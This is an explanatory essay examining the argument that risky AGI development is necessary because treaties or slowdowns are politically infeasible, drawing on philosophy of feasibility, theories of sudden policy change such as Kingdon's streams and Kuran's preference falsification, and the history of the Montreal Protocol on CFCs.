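# Crises, Sudden Shifts in Political Feasibility, and the Claim That Risky AI Is Necessary

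## Where does political feasibility enter the claim that risky AI is necessary?

The necessity claim is that people may build dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) because no less risky alternative would work in time. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many researchers think AGI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, because its makers do not yet know how to ensure that it pursues the aims they intend (the "alignment" problem). Defenders of the necessity claim often grant this, but they argue that a world without AGI is also dangerous and that the less risky ways of making that world safer are not politically feasible.

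Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. There is a serious background risk, a yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than the AI in question, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.
2. The AI would reduce that risk.
3. No less risky alternative, such as a treaty, a coordinated slowdown or better pandemic defence, would serve the same end in time.
4. So the risk of building the AI is justified.

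Strictly, the conclusion does not follow yet, because an AI could remove a small danger and bring a large one. The argument also needs the premise that the AI would remove more risk than it adds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness has this structure. Technical work on alignment bears on premise 2 and on how much risk the AI would remove and add. Premise 3 is a claim about governments, firms and voters. Anyone who asserts it is making a feasibility estimate, which is a judgment of how likely the relevant actors are to achieve an arrangement by a stated date if they try.

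Defenders of the claim often don't say by what date a treaty would have to arrive to be "in time." A danger like nuclear war has some chance of happening every year, so there is no fixed deadline. Each year of waiting for a treaty adds some exposure, and the treaty is too late only when the added exposure outweighs the danger of the AI. AGI cannot reduce nuclear risk before it exists, so waiting for a treaty that took full effect in the year AGI arrived would add no exposure compared with relying on AGI.

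### The "exit strategy" argument about nuclear war

One defender of rapid AI development, writing in the early 2020s, based the whole argument on nuclear risk. Since August 1945 humanity has had the means to destroy its civilisation. Financial, ecological and territorial crises that could not end civilisation by themselves make war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear. In 1983 a Soviet false alarm and a NATO exercise that Moscow suspected of being cover for a real attack happened within three months of each other. The defender argued that an accident or a political failure will eventually come unless the yearly risk falls. The arithmetic supports this part of the argument, since at an assumed constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%.

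On this view, one exit is "organic stabilization", the gradual social development that makes war less attractive. Conquest is less profitable when wealth comes from skill and technology than when it came from land, and trade and personal ties between national elites further reduce the appeal of war. The other exit is a technological rescue. AGI is the leading candidate because it could forecast better than people, propose better political settlements, and have no national interest of its own. Since the organic route has proved fragile, the defender concludes that speeding up is prudent and that anyone who wants to ban AGI should propose a different exit strategy.

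The case against the organic route is an estimate of feasibility based on recent history. For about twenty-five years from 1991, the trends looked good. Then, in less than ten years, Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Russia turned to war in Ukraine, and North Korea enlarged its arsenal. One can reasonably infer that institutions are less reliable than they looked in 1995. But the same history is also a reason to be less confident in the pessimistic estimate. The outlook reversed within a decade, against the expectations of most observers, and it may reverse again. The argument gives no reason to think that the low point will last.

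Two concessions weaken premise 3 further. The defender grants that the organic route is not wholly impracticable, even as a permanent solution, and lists other technologies that would reduce the damage from a nuclear war: dispersed manufacturing and small power plants that leave fewer bottlenecks to target, missile defences launched on cheap rockets, and artificial food for a nuclear winter. Each would be at least partly a less risky alternative, though missile defence could also unsettle deterrence. The defender also doubted that AGI was close. If AGI is far off, premise 3 has to hold for all the years until it arrives, which is a much stronger claim than that no treaty is available this year.

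The demand for an exit strategy has some force, since a ban on AGI would leave the nuclear danger unchanged. But a critic who thinks AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons might gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a decade of alignment research, even without a plan to end the nuclear danger. This position does require that a pause be achievable.

### When the alternative is a slowdown of AI itself

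The second form of the necessity claim concerns political feasibility. The background risk is now an AI that someone else builds, such as a careless company or a hostile state, and the less risky alternative is a slowdown that all the leading developers follow. Premise 3 becomes the claim that they will never agree to one, and the conclusion is that the more careful developer should build the AI first.

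The change matters because a writer who doubts that the nuclear powers will disarm usually has no say in whether they do, while a company or government that calls an AI slowdown infeasible may be one of the parties whose consent the slowdown requires. Whether that party's own reluctance can count as evidence of infeasibility depends on what "feasible" means, which political philosophers have studied in some detail.

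### What "feasible" means

Most of the recent discussion starts from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility*, which treats feasibility as a relation between agents, actions and outcomes in a particular historical setting. It proposes two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if the attempt would break no hard constraint. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another when the agent who tries for it is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

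Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, cannot change. Soft constraints, such as public opinion, alliances, economic systems and entrenched institutions, can change over time, and they make an outcome less likely without ruling it out. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) formalizes this distinction. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if some agent has an action A for which P(O | A) > 0. Its scalar feasibility is P(O | A\*), where A\* is the action, among those open to any agent, that makes O most likely.

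An AI treaty breaks no law of physics, so it easily passes the binary test of feasibility. Someone who calls it infeasible can defensibly mean only that its scalar feasibility is low. Lawford-Smith observes that an outcome with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, and preventing a global catastrophe is among the strongest candidates.

The phrase "if they try" keeps an agent's own unwillingness from making an action infeasible. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, consider a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss his daughter's hockey game. His going is improbable, but it would be odd to call it infeasible, since nothing would stop him if he got up. They therefore define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Lawford-Smith concludes that in politics, too, an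 agent's own motivation does not limit what is feasible for that agent, while other people's motivation does, as a soft constraint. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, but hardly feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on him letting them leave.

Whether a slowdown is politically feasible depends on the agent. A company may fairly cite its rivals' determination to race as a constraint on what it can achieve, but not its own determination to race. Similarly, a minister who says her country will never sign an agreement to slow down, when her government could sign one tomorrow, is treating an intention as an obstacle.

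The conditional definition has difficulty with groups, though. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, imagines everyone on Earth touching their nose next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so the definition makes this highly feasible, which seems absurd when nobody could organise it. She also discusses a case from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a patient needs one surgeon to cut and another to stitch. Each expects the other to go golfing, and cutting without stitching would only make the patient's death more painful. Stemplowska concludes that if neither surgeon can reach the other, saving the patient is not feasible for them, because neither has reason to do their part.

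AI developers who each expect the others to race resemble these surgeons, except that they can talk to one another. So it is an empirical question how much a slowdown is infeasible for lack of coordination and how much for lack of will. The answer can change when someone sets up a communication channel or finds a way to check compliance.

Another objection is that the conditional definition is too generous. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* points to obstacles that keep agents from trying at all. The definition leaves these out because it considers only what would happen if agents tried. This matters for the necessity claim because a treaty that would work if governments attempted it lowers nobody's risk if no government will attempt it. Premise 3 therefore needs a forecast of what will happen as well as a judgment of what the parties could do.

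### Three questions about one treaty

A treaty could limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The question of whether such a treaty is feasible could mean at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Asking whether something is *feasible now* means holding today's soft constraints fixed and working out what the best available action could achieve. The answer depends on how long a period "now" covers. Southwood notes in *The feasibility issue* that it seems more feasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum-seekers this year than this week. More generally, Lawford-Smith argues that nobody can decisively call an outcome infeasible without being fairly explicit about when and where it is supposed to come about.

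Whether an option will become feasible by the relevant date depends on whether the constraints on it will change. Hamlin's example is space flight, which was infeasible in the early twentieth century given what people then knew, although no law of nature forbade it. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) gives the political example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6% of Americans in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Silva attributes the shift partly to younger generations replacing older ones and partly to people changing their minds.

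The philosopher David Wiens has objected to saying that an outcome becomes feasible. He argues that if a long series of steps leads to an outcome, the outcome was feasible all along, by a complicated route. Silva replies that legal same-sex marriage was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any route, since it had to wait for public opinion to change. The choice of wording matters little for the necessity claim, because premise 3 requires a probability of success by a stated year.

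A more troublesome objection, which Silva takes from Wiens and David Miller, is that people cannot see far enough ahead to make such judgments. Silva accepts this for projects five centuries away but resists it for those a few decades away, because legislators already pass laws that take effect much later. France's 2017 plan to end the sale of petrol and diesel cars by 2040 also illustrates this, though Silva leaves open whether France would put it into law this way. The relevant dates for AI are probably well within a few decades. They may even be too soon for slow changes such as generational replacement to help, which is why sudden changes matter so much here.

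The treaty may be unlikely only because the people who call it impossible will not try to achieve it. In that case the obstacle is their own unwillingness, which does not excuse them for building dangerous AI. The same holds for obstacles they created, though that case is harder. Brennan and Southwood discuss a man who promises to meet someone at six but goes to a film at five, which makes it impossible to keep his promise. They accept that a person ought to do only what is feasible, but argue that feasibility constrains judgments of his conduct less tightly than it constrains what he ought to do now. A laboratory that has raced its rivals into refusing a pause is in a similar position, and it may also have a duty to make a pause feasible again.

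An executive who says that a slowdown is infeasible may well be right about this year. But if the executive uses that claim to justify a ten-year programme, it becomes a forecast for all ten years, and it may depend throughout on the executive's own refusal to take part. The philosopher Daniel Guillery argues against attempts to give feasibility a single yes-or-no definition, and a sensible first reply to any claim of infeasibility is to ask which facts the speaker is holding fixed.

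Mistakes about feasibility do more damage than an ordinary misjudged probability. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argues that feasibility claims serve to settle which options people deliberate about at all. Brennan and Southwood add that ruling some options out indirectly rules others in. For example, a guest who has missed the only flight to a wedding can no longer attend, and so ought to call and apologise. The necessity claim has this form. If the treaty and the slowdown are ruled out as infeasible, only building the AI remains, and no one has weighed its dangers against a treaty's modest chance of success.

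### Discounting a feasibility estimate

To discount a feasibility estimate is to give a present estimate less weight because conditions may change before the date that matters. It has nothing to do with the economist's practice of valuing future benefits less than present ones. Let p₀ be the chance that the parties achieve an arrangement by the relevant date if today's soft constraints persist, p₁ the chance if those constraints shift, and q the chance that they shift early enough. The overall estimate is then

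P = (1 − q)p₀ + q·p₁.

With invented figures of p₀ = 5%, p₁ = 50% and q = 20%, the result is 14%, nearly three times p₀. Someone who reports only the 5% is in effect assuming that today's politics are permanent, so that q is zero.

The correction can be downward, because constraints can tighten and make p₁ lower than p₀. Anyone who estimated the prospects of organic stabilization in 1995 should have allowed for that too. Advocates of treaties also can't choose whatever value of q suits their argument. Silva rejects the idea that people should presume a distant goal feasible when nobody can show otherwise, because the same reasoning would justify any belief that nobody can disprove.

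The best evidence for the size of q is the record of cooperation that people once thought infeasible. Some of it became law within months of a crisis, while other crises changed very little. How much should we rely on today's estimate of feasibility when judging whether risky AI is necessary?

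## Why can political feasibility change suddenly?

Policy often stays the same for decades and then changes a lot at once. If soft constraints changed only slowly, today's feasibility estimates would hold up well for several years, and the chance q of an early enough shift would be small. Social scientists have four main explanations for sudden shifts. John Kingdon, Thomas Birkland, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, working together, developed theirs by studying policymaking in the United States. The economist Timur Kuran developed his by studying revolutions.

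### Kingdon: problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three "streams" run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps after an accident or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue about them, often for years. The political stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests.

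A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives a proposal its chance. Someone still has to connect the problem, the proposal and the politics, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Advocates of federal money for urban mass transit, for example, presented nearly the same proposal first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and later as an answer to the energy shortage, and its prospects changed along the way.

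Windows close quickly, so a government can adopt only what specialists have already worked out. Such earlier work is one reason the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals could follow so soon after the discovery of the ozone hole. Some windows open predictably, as when a new government takes office or a programme comes up for renewal, but accidents open them without warning. Kingdon's account does little to explain whether a law will last once it passes. It is also difficult to test, because observers usually recognise a window by the policy that passed during it.

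Confident claims that a policy is infeasible can be self-fulfilling. Kingdon found that specialists keep a proposal alive only if they think it technically workable, compatible with prevailing values and likely to win acceptance. They therefore tend to drop proposals they consider hopeless long before any politician rejects them. If experts decide that an AI treaty is infeasible and never draft its inspection rules, there will be no treaty to adopt when a political opportunity arises.

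The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, applies Kingdon's framework to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot had 100 million users within two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, European legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. But no binding international agreement followed, and Britain's summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. The release opened a policy window, but only for domestic measures and new institutions.

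### Birkland: which events move an agenda

Kingdon treated disasters as one of several things that can open a policy window, and Birkland asked which disasters do so. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that does harm or points to greater future harm, that concentrates that harm in a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time.

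Political feasibility can change suddenly when the public learns of a danger as soon as officials and companies do. Governments and industries usually learn first and can choose how to present it. When an oil tanker runs aground in front of television cameras, they lose that advantage, and groups that have complained for years get a hearing. Concentrated harm can also change what is feasible, because its victims can find one another and organise.

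Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to its political effect. Hurricanes caused enormous damage but led to much less discussion of new policy than earthquakes did. Birkland attributed the difference to scientists and engineers having organised to press for earthquake preparedness, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby.

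A focusing event can put an issue on the agenda within days, but a law takes months or years and may never pass. Attention also fades. Researchers at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, reviewed past crises for lessons about AI and found that opportunities for change close as political constraints return, interests regroup or a new crisis takes over. Birkland's work can suggest what kind of event would move an agenda and who would have to be organised beforehand, but not when the event will happen or whether the resulting law will be good.

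### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. They argue that Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most issues to small communities of agencies, committees and interest groups. Such a community can keep its policy stable for decades as long as outsiders see the policy favourably and the community controls the places where officials make decisions.

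Civilian nuclear power in the United States is their best-known example. In the 1950s its supporters ran it with little interference, and it had a reputation for cheap, modern energy. Press coverage then became more critical, and opponents challenged it in licensing hearings, the courts and other congressional committees. Each success attracted more attention and more opponents, and the feedback that had kept the policy stable now sped up its decline.

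Budgets provide broader evidence. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues calculated the yearly percentage change in dozens of categories of US federal spending since 1947 and plotted all the changes together. If budget-makers responded in proportion to many independent pieces of information, the changes should form roughly a bell curve. The actual distribution has a much taller peak, because most budgets barely change each year. It also has fewer moderate changes and far more very large ones than a bell curve would. In a 2009 article, the same researchers and others reported a similar pattern in the public budgets of several countries.

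Their interpretation is that institutions resist pressure until it is too strong to resist, and then overreact. A related 2003 study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen supports this. The harder it was to act within an American institution, the more its output consisted of long quiet periods and large jumps.

The budget data show that large changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, but not that disasters caused these changes. Pooling stable programmes with volatile ones would also produce a tall peak and fat tails, even if each programme followed its own bell curve. The tails include deep cuts as well as large increases.

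The theory predicts that policy change will be rare and fast. It also predicts that change will be fairly durable, because a new community of insiders forms around the new policy and defends it. A theory based on public attention alone would predict less lasting change. But the theory can't be used to predict which policy will change next, when, or in which direction. For estimating feasibility, its main lesson is that a long record of small changes is weak evidence against a large one.

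### Kuran: people who hide their views

Unlike the other three explanations, which start from policy, Kuran's starts from the people whose apparent consent keeps an arrangement in place. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A government that most citizens privately detest can therefore look unshakeable, even to them.

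In his model, each person sides publicly either with the government or with the opposition. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how far she privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of people she expects to support it openly. She joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the size of that side. N is a person's satisfaction from being honest about her views. As S rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a threshold, a level of open opposition at which she will change sides. The idea of a threshold comes from the sociologist Granovetter (1978), who used the example of a riot. Each person's chance of arrest falls as more people take part, and people differ in how much safety they require before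 joining.

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, illustrates the process with a society of ten people. Each person joins the open opposition once it reaches a threshold share of the population. The thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. The next two would join only at 20%, so they stay silent, and so does everybody else.

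Suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad experience with an official, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, and the opposition grows from 10% to 20%. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20, who joins and brings it to 30%. The person with a threshold of 30 follows, then the one with 40, and so on until the opposition reaches 90%. The last person, who would join only if everyone already had, remains loyal.

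If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad experience would have raised opposition to 20% and no further. A pollster who knew the average threshold almost exactly would still not know which of these societies was about to have a revolution. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes in threshold models are highly sensitive to small changes in the thresholds.

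Kuran made the same point in a 1989 article with a measure of "revolutionary potential". He compared two imaginary societies that look equally calm to an outside observer because nobody opposes the government openly. In the first, people would have to expect the opposition to exceed 50% before it started to grow by itself, and it would then settle at 80%. In the second, they would have to expect it to exceed only 20%, and it would then become unanimous. Kuran defined revolutionary potential as the size of the eventual change minus the necessary jump, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

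### The surprise of 1989

If Kuran is right, even well-informed people should fail to foresee revolutions, and there is good evidence that they do. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would stay in power.

The East European revolutions of 1989 were just as unexpected. Kuran arranged for the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, to ask East Germans between 17 February and 15 March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) reports that 76% said it had completely surprised them, 18% had expected it but not so quickly, and only 5% had expected it. Some of the surprise may have been about how peaceful the revolution was. But people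 usually exaggerate how well they foresaw an event once they know the outcome, so the true share who were surprised may have been even higher.

Leaders in Moscow did no better. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall fell. Its members instead heard a report about possible secession in the Baltic republics.

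The speed of the 1989 revolutions also fits Kuran's account. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann traced the Leipzig demonstrations, which ran for thirteen Mondays that autumn and drew more than 300,000 people at their peak. Success in one country also encouraged people in the next, and each successive revolution took less time, according to a blog summary of Kuran's article (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). But East Germans had also revolted in 1953, and Soviet troops crushed them. A bandwagon can stop if the authorities are able and willing to raise everyone's thresholds again by force.

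Kuran's explanation is not the only one. His model assumes that individuals ignore their own influence on the outcome because it is negligible. But the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp found in 1990 surveys of East Germans that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If that belief brought them onto the streets, the model leaves out an important motive. The mechanism may also be uncommon. Lustick and Miodownik (2020) tested it with computer simulations in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* and found that such cascades were possible but rare. Apparent calm is therefore not evidence that a large change is close, although it does not rule one out.

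In Kuran's account, supporters of the old order have reason to hide their views after a revolution, so the new arrangement can look more popular than it is. Revolutionary leaders who remember how quickly their predecessors fell often turn to repression. A sudden reversal therefore remains possible, and it would be as hard to foresee as the original revolution.

Democracies have anonymous polls and secret ballots, so less public opinion is hidden than in East Germany. In democracies, Kuran's mechanism probably applies better to small groups whose careers depend on their colleagues' approval, such as officials, scientists and company executives, than to the general public. An executive who praises the AI race in public but would support a slowdown if half the industry did has a threshold in Kuran's sense.

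### Do these mechanisms work between rival states?

Most of this evidence comes from single countries, and agreements between rival states are harder to reach. A government can pass a law over a minority's objections, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a "two-level game", in which negotiators need terms that satisfy both the other side and the people who must ratify the treaty at home. A treaty therefore has to be politically feasible in several countries at the same time.

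Suppose, for illustration, that each of two rival governments has a 20% chance in any year of a political opening for a treaty. If the openings are independent, both occur in the same year only 4% of the time. If a single shock causes both, they can coincide up to 20% of the time. Chatham House accordingly expects lasting international reform to follow most easily from crises that harm all the major powers equally. By contrast, Birkland finds that concentrated harm helps an issue onto the agenda at home, so a disaster in one country may do much to produce a domestic law but almost nothing to produce a treaty.

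The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to major reforms at the American nuclear regulator and a new industry body to inspect plants. Foreign governments studied the reports and reviewed their own rules. No treaty followed, which The Option Space attributes to the lack of cross-border harm.

Harm across borders is not enough to make international action feasible. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of an international institution with the authority or procedures to act. A national legislature can take up an issue at any time, but an international equivalent has to be set up before the crisis.

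Kuran's threshold model partly applies to treaties, since governments are often more willing to join when others have joined. But one holdout hardly mattered in his ten-person society, whereas the holdout from a treaty to restrain a race may be the strongest competitor. His 1989 model weights people by their influence and assumes that no individual's weight is large. That assumption fails for advanced AI, where the United States and China have most of the influence. If either refuses regardless of the terms, agreement among all the others would achieve little.

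Applying punctuated equilibrium theory to treaties is an extrapolation. The theory might seem to fit them especially well, because treaties are harder to conclude than domestic laws and so should show longer periods without change and larger jumps. But major treaties are too few to yield a distribution comparable to that of budgets, which provide a figure every year for every programme.

Sudden domestic change can still alter what rivals can agree on. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 until early 1989 without agreement. New talks opened in March 1989, and in November 1990 the two sides signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft across the continent. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev deserves part of the credit because he had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988, before the 1989 uprisings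 in Eastern Europe. But by the time the two sides signed, communist governments had fallen there and Germany had reunified, which removed much of the reason for keeping those forces in place.

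## How did a global ban on ozone-destroying chemicals become possible?

The best-known case of a policy suddenly becoming feasible is the agreement to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit to CFCs, but by June 1990 they had agreed that industrial countries would stop production within ten years. CFCs had seemed ideal since their invention around 1930 because they were cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits.

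### Eleven years without a binding limit

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs in the air. Most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops and sea life.

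*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, responded. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that more than 200,000 American jobs depended on the industry. Consumers acted before Congress did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, other brands followed, and in 1978 the United States banned nearly all use of CFCs in aerosols. State Department officials later noted that the European Community and Japan did not follow. By one estimate, American producers lost a fifth of the global market because of the ban.

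Interest then faded in the early 1980s. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences cut the forecast of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. International talks under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, which they had already stopped using or were phasing out. The European Community instead offered a cap on production capacity, at a time when its companies had plenty of unused capacity.

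The Vienna Convention of March 1985 covered research, cooperation and monitoring and contained no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the delegates attached a resolution that started work on a separate protocol about CFCs. In May 1985, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s, a loss that became known as the "ozone hole."

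### What people thought achievable in 1985 and 1986

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that when the talks began "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed." In an earlier address to physicists, he said that even in 1986 and 1987 few observers believed governments could agree on strong controls. A negotiator has some reason to remember the odds as longer than they were, so his account is worth checking against what people wrote and did at the time.

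In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644*, European Commission officials told ministers in November 1985 that they had to postpone a promised review of CFC policy until the second half of 1986. They expected the UN talks to produce a protocol but made no commitments about its content. They were waiting for a major international report on the ozone layer, due at the end of the year, and did not mention the Antarctic findings. Delegates to a 1986 UNEP workshop in Virginia heard an appeal for compromise after disagreements at an earlier session in Rome.

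One company put $10 million into a new CFC plant. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes Rowland's complaint about the investment: industry had become "so confident that there will be no further regulation" that it was adding capacity.

The American government was more ambitious. In November 1986 it aimed for an early freeze on emissions, long-term cuts of as much as 95%, and regular reviews of the science, according to a White House memorandum in the Reagan Library (2024). This was an opening position, and it does not show that American officials expected to get 95%. So informed people in 1985 and 1986 seem to have expected a protocol, but a weak one.

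Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and the outlook changed the following spring. In April, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, gathered a small group of delegation heads in Geneva and produced a draft. According to a State Department report published by the National Security Archive, the draft provided for a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut two years later and a further cut of 30%. In June, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in a letter among the State Department papers that agreement was within reach, largely on American terms. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

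These are the limits on CFCs that industrial countries accepted at each step:

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | None |
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

### Did the ozone hole cause the shift?

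"The hole changed everything," Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. "It got the governments to believe there is a problem." The timing fits his account, since the Montreal signing came 28 months after the British paper on the hole.

Benedick, one of the negotiators, testified that the treaty was preventive action against a danger that still rested on theory, not a response to a harmful event. During the talks, he said, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that existing models had not predicted and that might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the fullest scholarly history, also gives the hole a small part in the 1987 agreement. It puts more weight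 on the international assessment that about 150 scientists began in 1984, which gave the two sides a common body of science.

Governments had agreed in Vienna to negotiate a protocol before the paper came out, so the hole can't explain why the negotiations took place. There was no proof that CFCs had caused the hole until after the signing. Scientists were flying research aircraft over Antarctica while the delegates met in Montreal, and they announced the first results about two weeks later.

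But people outside the negotiations did not have to wait for proof. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole drew attention from the press and the public that a slowly falling trend never could have, and they call it a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one. In the spring of 1986, American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. This pressure reached the negotiators through the governments that instructed them, so Benedick could benefit from the hole in Washington without using it in his arguments in Geneva. How much he benefited is hard to establish, because the EPA was already under legal pressure to act and Thomas might have pushed for cuts anyway.

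The ozone hole clearly mattered after 1987. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, confirmed that CFCs caused it. The panel also found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither result, so they were probably too optimistic about the future as well. This evidence led to the faster phase-out timetables of 1990 and 1992.

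The discovery of the ozone hole was less of a lucky accident than people often suppose. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, NASA, an American group at the South Pole or Japanese scientists would soon have found the hole if the British had not, with much the same effect on the talks. The blog attributes the failure to spot the hole earlier in satellite data to poor communication between research groups. This contradicts a popular story, which Benedick repeated, that computers had automatically thrown out the low readings.

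### When DuPont changed its mind, and whether it had a substitute

By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but each was either too toxic or too expensive, and in the early 1980s the company stopped paying for the research. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never have competed with CFCs on price. The Option Space is therefore only partly right when it lists ready-made substitutes among the reasons that the ozone hole led to action and says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives.

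DuPont's position changed in stages. In June 1986 two of its scientists began reviewing the evidence. Using models similar to those in the international assessment, they concluded that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. That month, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), CFC makers suggested that safe substitutes might be possible for a high enough price. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 producers and users of CFCs accepted international limits on growth, and DuPont followed with its own announcement.

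DuPont backed the Montreal terms but kept arguing that the science justified only a limit on production. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* cites a letter in which Heckert later told the Senate that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." But in March 1988, less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

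DuPont said that science had driven each of its decisions. Maxwell and Briscoe think that profit mattered too. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Few firms could make the substitutes, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, adds in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* that the market leaders expected regulation to hurt them less than new competitors in countries such as Mexico, India and China. DuPont officials denied that expiring patents had any influence.

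The threat of regulation at home pushed in the same direction. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA to make it control CFCs, and a July 1986 memorandum in the State Department papers discusses the case. If the talks failed, a court might force the United States to act alone, and American companies would lose out, as they had with aerosols. A treaty would at least bind their European rivals. Those rivals suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and reluctantly accepted limits that still left room for growth.

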